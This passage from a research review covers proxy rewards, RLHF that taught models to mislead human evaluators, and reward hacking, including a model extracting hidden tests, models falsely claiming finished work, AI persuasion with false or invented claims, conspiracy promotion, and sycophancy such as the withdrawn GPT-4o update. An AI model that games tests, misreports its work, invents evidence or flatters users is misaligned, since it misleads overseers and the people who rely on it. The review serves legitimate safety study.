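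Later work used bigger models but kept this limitation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and studied how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In theory, if true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The comparisons contain limited information about which answers are good, so beyond some point further optimisation gains nothing more from them and may do harm.

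The results matched the predicted dependence on M. When the comparisons contained no errors, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. The curve also fitted well when added noise reversed about a third of the labels. The exact formula is uncertain, because log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. Under either formula, the returns from more comparisons diminish steeply. Over the experiments' range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by 40%, and another 40% rise would require about 60 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and tests in which training changes the language model.

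### People as judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to measure the missing gap on two tasks. In the reading task, a model was given a long passage and a question, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five readers who had no time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

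They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments from this same task, and once with a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

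Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

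| | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often, but its correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance.

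The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Most of the evaluators, not just a few gullible ones, made more mistakes after training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the task and reward).

Before training, the reading model often revealed its mistakes by starting to defend one answer and ending up defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the key. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the tests in the key, but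 its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

A control run helps to identify the cause. Wen and colleagues trained the models again, this time rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed the whole set of tests, and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, so the training method worked. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had after training on the proxies. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the reading model hadn't been rewarded for explaining its answers well, which left evaluators unsure. A developer who used human approval to choose between the two kinds of training would probably have kept the proxy training, which hadn't improved the answers.

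These results might have been somewhat better without the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which hardly anyone can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, the reward was a pair of simple tests, so it is less surprising that the trained model's programs passed the evaluators' simple tests. The reading results are harder to dismiss, because both reward models had learned from people's judgements and both led evaluators to accept more wrong answers. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Evaluators might miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, but a stronger model might also learn to do the task.

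Training on general ratings can also bring a model closer to some goals and further from others. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on people's preferences for helpful and harmless replies, then tested them on separate benchmarks. After training, the models failed to recognise morally wrong actions about 40% of the time, down from 57%. But their accuracy on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness fell by an average of 25%. Most of this loss occurred before any reward was optimised, when the models learned to imitate the replies that people had preferred. The result is therefore better evidence about the data than about over-optimisation, which an experimenter who compared only the original and finished models would have missed.

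### Tests and rubrics as rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. An invented statistic doesn't improve the score on such a check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that these "verifiable" rewards are still proxies. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that works out a proof gets the same reward as one that guesses the answer and makes up the steps. A model that can edit files may also be able to rewrite the tests. Exploiting a score in ways like these, without doing the intended work, is called *reward hacking*.

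For tasks without a single right answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have another model grade the work against it. A rubric for medical advice might award a point for telling patients when to see a doctor. A model could earn that point by ending every answer with a stock sentence, even when it doesn't fit the patient's case. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where a model can learn its grader's blind spots. If developers then update the grader and the model together, both may end up with the same blind spots.

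The survey's general explanation is that every score reduces many qualities to one number, so good and bad work can get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. This hypothesis is meant to organise earlier findings and doesn't predict how often a particular reward will fail. For some tasks, such as multiplying two large numbers, the score loses nothing important because the user doesn't care how the model found the answer.

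Testers can catch reward hacking by setting a programming task that has no honest solution. The right answer is to say that the task is impossible, and a model can pass the tests only by cheating. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from two developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. The first figure counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false reports, so they don't show which model is more honest, and neither shows how often the models cheat on ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues say that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, but that many of the errors are still relatively easy to catch.

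### Passing the tests and passing review

In software, we can also check automatic tests against a fuller standard, the judgment of the people who maintain an open-source program. When they decide which changes to accept, they look at more than whether the program runs. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares maintainers' decisions with test results from SWE-bench Verified. This is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests for whether a proposed fix works.

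METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and asked them to review 296 fixes written by AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and that the projects had accepted years before. They would have accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes.

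Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem. The opposite error, where a good fix fails the tests, was rare. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found this error in only one problem.

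METR compared two ways of marking finished work, so the study can't show whether training on tests caused the gap. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt at each fix, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic tools, and newer models may do better. Test scores also seemed to have risen faster than maintainers' approval, but this trend was weak and depended on which models METR included.

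The 68% baseline shows that the fuller standard is uncertain, because maintainers disagreed with decisions their own projects had made about the same code. The average accepted fix written by a person got about 90% of the way to what the reviewers wanted, which suggests that many disagreements were about finishing touches. When METR instead counted every fix that got more than 80% of the way as acceptable, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was about as large.

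### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

METR also publishes a widely used measure called the *time horizon*. To calculate it, METR gives a model programming tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

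| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of the three figures is about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

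The model did the same things in every row of the table. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures how well the model passes tests by any means. Leaving it out avoids both problems but removes the results of several of the longest and most informative tasks. A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but someone would still have to decide what the measurement is for. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

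### Narrowing the gap

Some changes to training have made the proxy match the goal more closely. In the gold-model experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers measured these gains by the gold score, so the gains apply to people only as far as the gold model resembles them.

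Gao and colleagues found that the popular penalty for drifting from the original model gave no benefit beyond stopping training earlier, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on the settings they used. Collecting fresh ratings during training and building a new reward model from them is more promising. If training covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, their formula predicts a gold score higher by βd log k. With the earlier values for reinforcement learning (β = 0.4 and d = 4.5), two rounds would add about 1.2 to the peak score of 1.8. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

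Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. This catches faults that only one model has, but not faults they all share. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, including one whose title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Detecting a misleading answer afterwards has proved harder. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. Using the answer key, Wen and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF. A detector that works on deliberately planted faults may therefore miss the faults that training produces by accident.

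A fall in detected cheating would be similarly hard to interpret, because a later model might have become either more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, as this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It praised OpenAI for not training on the model's written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to stop writing them down. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't distinguish greater honesty from better concealment, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Its own access came under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

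## Experiments on persuasion, agreement and truth

Wen and colleagues asked people to mark a model's work, but most people who talk to an AI system are making up their own minds, perhaps about politics or a quarrel with a friend. A developer can easily measure whether such a conversation changed someone's opinion or whether they liked it. Finding out whether it left them better informed is much harder. Several large experiments since 2024 have studied systems that researchers selected or instructed to persuade or to agree, and some also checked whether the systems' claims were true.

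### Selecting replies that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and which of eight strategies to use, and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The accuracy scores it gave the claims correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

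The researchers tried two kinds of *post-training*, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one that the reward model predicted would move their opinion most. This is best-of-n sampling, with replies scored by predicted change of opinion rather than by truth.

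Imitation made no clear difference to persuasion. The reward model raised the average effect of two open models by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller one's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to give the reward model much choice. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues report gains of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting.

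The 27% came from a change of instructions. Models asked only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models asked to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

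The best predictor of success was *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the conditions. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
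|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Model told to use made-up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

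The researchers assigned the instructions and the reward model at random, so it is fairly certain that these caused both the gain in persuasion and the loss of accuracy. The experiments don't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test of whether lying helps, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of solid ones.

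In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were false, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16%. Their listeners therefore heard about seven false claims instead of one, but also about fifteen true ones instead of five. It is unclear whether this left them better or worse informed, because the study checked the claims they heard but not the beliefs they formed. Most of the opinions were about policy, where there are no known correct answers to check them against.

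### AI systems against expert persuaders

People also persuade each other with selective or false claims, so a comparison with human persuaders is useful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change a participant's mind, usually about a British policy issue. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. The skilled human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them also helped choose the issues and had three weeks to prepare.

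| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points, but the AI still moved them 4.1 points more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

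The number of claims in a conversation again predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not recognise the false ones. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to feeling that they had learned a lot. This fits the earlier finding that lying doesn't help. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so selecting for persuasion favours neither, and a system will use whichever is easier to produce.

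But greater persuasiveness did not always mean lower accuracy. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

A final experiment tested whether the AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to raising money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The experiment measured how much people gave, but not whether giving was the right decision for them.

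### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI system greatly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many researchers had thought it almost impossible to shift these beliefs by briefly presenting evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by repeating the experiment with 2,193 Americans and removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the AI argued against it.

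| Version of the conversation | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original version | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Original version | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 points |
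| Conversation about something else | 1.4 points |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Comparisons within the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. The effect appeared even among people who distrusted AI and among those who considered the theory very important to their worldview.

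In these conversations, informing people worked about as well as trying to persuade them. This need not contradict Christiano's contrast between persuading a person and helping that person find out what is true, because the researchers had already chosen the side that the AI would argue. For most well-known conspiracy theories, that side is correct. Accurate evidence for a true conclusion is usually plentiful, so an AI looking for persuasive arguments will find many true ones even if its score doesn't reward accuracy, and each success moves the listener closer to the truth.

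In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI arguing for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Almost 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. The researchers checked the theories from the first three of their four experiments and found that about nine in ten were false.

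| Model | Belief after arguments against | Belief after arguments for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI moved people about equally far in either direction, so whether it makes their beliefs more accurate depends on how often it argues for the right side. If standard GPT-4o had these effects on every question, it would have to be right at least 48% of the time to do more good than harm, or at least 29% of the time with the instruction.

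The instruction worked partly because the model failed to argue for the theory it was supposed to promote in about 15% of those conversations, and participants' belief fell in them. This often happened because the accurate facts it brought up led it to argue against the theory instead. In the other conversations, it still misled people somewhat by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss. The remedy also depends on the model being able to tell which claims are accurate. GPT-4o has a good deal of information about famous conspiracy theories, but on an open question, neither it nor anyone else may be able to tell.

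A fourth experiment tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Even when told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and it reduced belief in them by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually obeyed, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but not all of them do.

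Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory changed their confidence by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Among models that followed their instructions, arguments against the theories had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguments for them. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when they have to endorse it publicly.

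Participants' ratings did not reliably indicate which AI had misled them. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative than the AI that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. Their trust in AI also rose at least as much after talking to it. When Costello and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, including only those in which the AI had followed instructions, ratings were slightly higher for the AI that argued against the theories.

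### Advice that agrees with the user

A system can also win approval by leaving a person's opinion alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they like to hear, in personal advice. They found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

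Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such approval. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either supported or criticised their behaviour.

| Supportive compared with critical reply | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
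|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the supportive AI more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who chose between the two systems by user ratings or return rates would keep the one that made people less willing to apologise. Many participants described the supportive AI as fair or objective, though it was only repeating their own view.

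In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy, but its replies influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise, rather than from the supportive AI making them less willing. The percentages also describe what people said they would do, but their messages to the other person differed in the same direction. Half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

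It is harder to tell whether support made the participants' judgement less accurate. For the imagined disputes, the verdict of the forum's readers serves as a rough answer key, but nobody established who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been right, in which case a critical AI that talked them into apologising made their judgement less accurate. The experiment shows that people can approve of advice that leaves them less willing to make amends, which matters even without an answer key. But to claim that the critical advice was better, we also have to judge that these people should have apologised.

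### Measuring whether people find the truth

An experiment on helping people find the truth would need a hidden answer key, like the training experiments, and an adviser that is sometimes wrong, since otherwise participants could always get the right answer by believing it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has both. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI system, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much participants still relied on the AI.

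When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no reliable difference, so participants learned whom to trust from the feedback rather than from the quality of the arguments. True answers were easier to argue for only when participants had been very confident to begin with.

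People could perhaps test an adviser on questions with known answers and then trust it on the rest. That assumes it is equally reliable on both, and a system trained only on checkable questions might not be.

A change in someone's confidence doesn't show whether they are closer to the truth, but a scoring rule can combine confidence with accuracy. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a woman is 50% sure of a claim, which gives her a score of 0.25 whether or not it is true. An adviser argues for the claim and raises her confidence to 90%. If the claim is true, her score improves to 0.01, but if it is false, her score worsens to 0.81. Such advice improves her average score only if the adviser is right more than 70% of the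 time, because 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. An experiment that measured only persuasion would count the 40-point increase as the same success whether or not the claim was true.

A related measure is *calibration*. People are well calibrated if the claims they are 80% sure of turn out to be true 80% of the time. But someone who answers "50%" to every two-choice question can be perfectly calibrated without learning anything. The Brier score rewards people both for being calibrated and for being more certain when they are right.

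Researchers can also ask people again after they have had time to think. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Asking again later helps separate a lasting change of mind from a momentary one, but people can forget good reasons and remember false claims.

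After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues gave participants a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth, the AI had made false claims while arguing *against* a theory, and most people's belief stayed reduced after those claims were corrected. So after the corrections, participants' beliefs reflected whether the AI's conclusion was true, although their first reactions had not.

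The comparison still favoured the truth, because participants learned that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI spoke last and had information about which claims to correct. A fairer test would match the two sides in skill and time and randomise their order. Debate experiments, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, use a similar arrangement.

Researchers could use these measures to assess advice on some of the questions behind Bob's vote. If Alice promises that her housing plan will lower rents, they could record Bob's confidence before and after he talks to an adviser, and score it some years later if she wins and carries out the plan. Bob would still have to decide for himself how to weigh lower rents against the other things he wants from society.

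## What records of deployed systems show

Records of deployed AI systems can show how proxies work under real incentives. Users bring their own problems and live with the results, and the company earns money if they keep coming back. In experiments, the researcher chooses the task and participants usually have little at stake. However, deployment records usually lack ground truth, because nobody has checked whether a user's new belief was true or a decision turned out well. They also tend to lack a control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have done without the system.

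Companies can create a control group by running an *A/B test*, in which some users get a new version and the others keep the old one. The test compares only what the company records, such as ratings, clicks and return visits. A new version that misleads people in a way they enjoy may well score better on these measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

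OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

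This signal is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 5.8 to 4.8. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 6 to 5.5.

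The new model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its results on standard test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Some of the experts who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, described the process as fairly extensive, with hundreds of signals to check before a release.

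None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. The failure is evidence that a proxy can improve without progress toward the goal, even when the developer knows the goal and has written it down.

OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good metrics or the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this decision was wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which removed much of the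 problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode supports both Christiano and his critics. Ratings, an A/B test and a large set of automatic checks all failed to detect a fault that people recognised within a weekend. But people did recognise it, and OpenAI corrected it after a few days, which is roughly how engineers hope iterative design will work.

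OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, partly because it was obvious and the previous version was still available. If the update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, the testers might not have noticed anything odd, the A/B test might still have looked good, and OpenAI would probably have kept the update. We can't infer from one withdrawal how many smaller shifts of this kind have stayed, or what happened to people who acted on the flattering advice. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI gave no figures on harm.

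The cause of the fault is less certain, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each of the changes may have contributed. It did not report training the same model again without the thumbs signal, a test that would have shown how much that signal mattered.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new models early and announce even small updates. It also promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when it uses feedback. This could reveal advice that people regret a month later, but not advice that has gradually changed what satisfies them. The most important promise was to block a release over a problem with the model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. Testers can then overrule the test results, but only if they recognise the fault and managers are willing to listen.

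### What users of Claude rated highly

A much larger study of real conversations also used thumbs ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to know how often such conversations might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values.

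Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would distort her belief about reality. It might pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when those are not her priorities, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might ask it to draft a public comment and send it unchanged, although it doesn't express her view, which would distort her action. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that any of these has happened. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

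A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion, and the rates below don't measure how often people were harmed. A patient's dependence on a doctor also creates this potential, even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

The researchers used language models to read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. About 80% of these ratings were positive. The rates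 of severe potential in the table come from Anthropic's published summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings once users appeared to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average, but with no confirmed examples |
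| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

In the most common pattern of distorted beliefs, the AI agreed with something the user already suspected. It less often invented claims outright. Some users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as evidence that someone was watching them, and the AI replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In conversations about actions, the AI often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users came back to say they had sent one and regretted it. Users had mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to it.

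In the last column of the table, ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. But the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just typed "I regretted it instantly" is likely to press thumbs-down. The result is therefore weak evidence that people eventually notice bad advice, since we learn little from it about those who acted on such advice and never complained. The classifier identified distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which would naturally go with a thumbs-up. Even so, people who have adopted a false belief can't be expected to report it, so developers can't use ratings to detect the cases they most need to know about.

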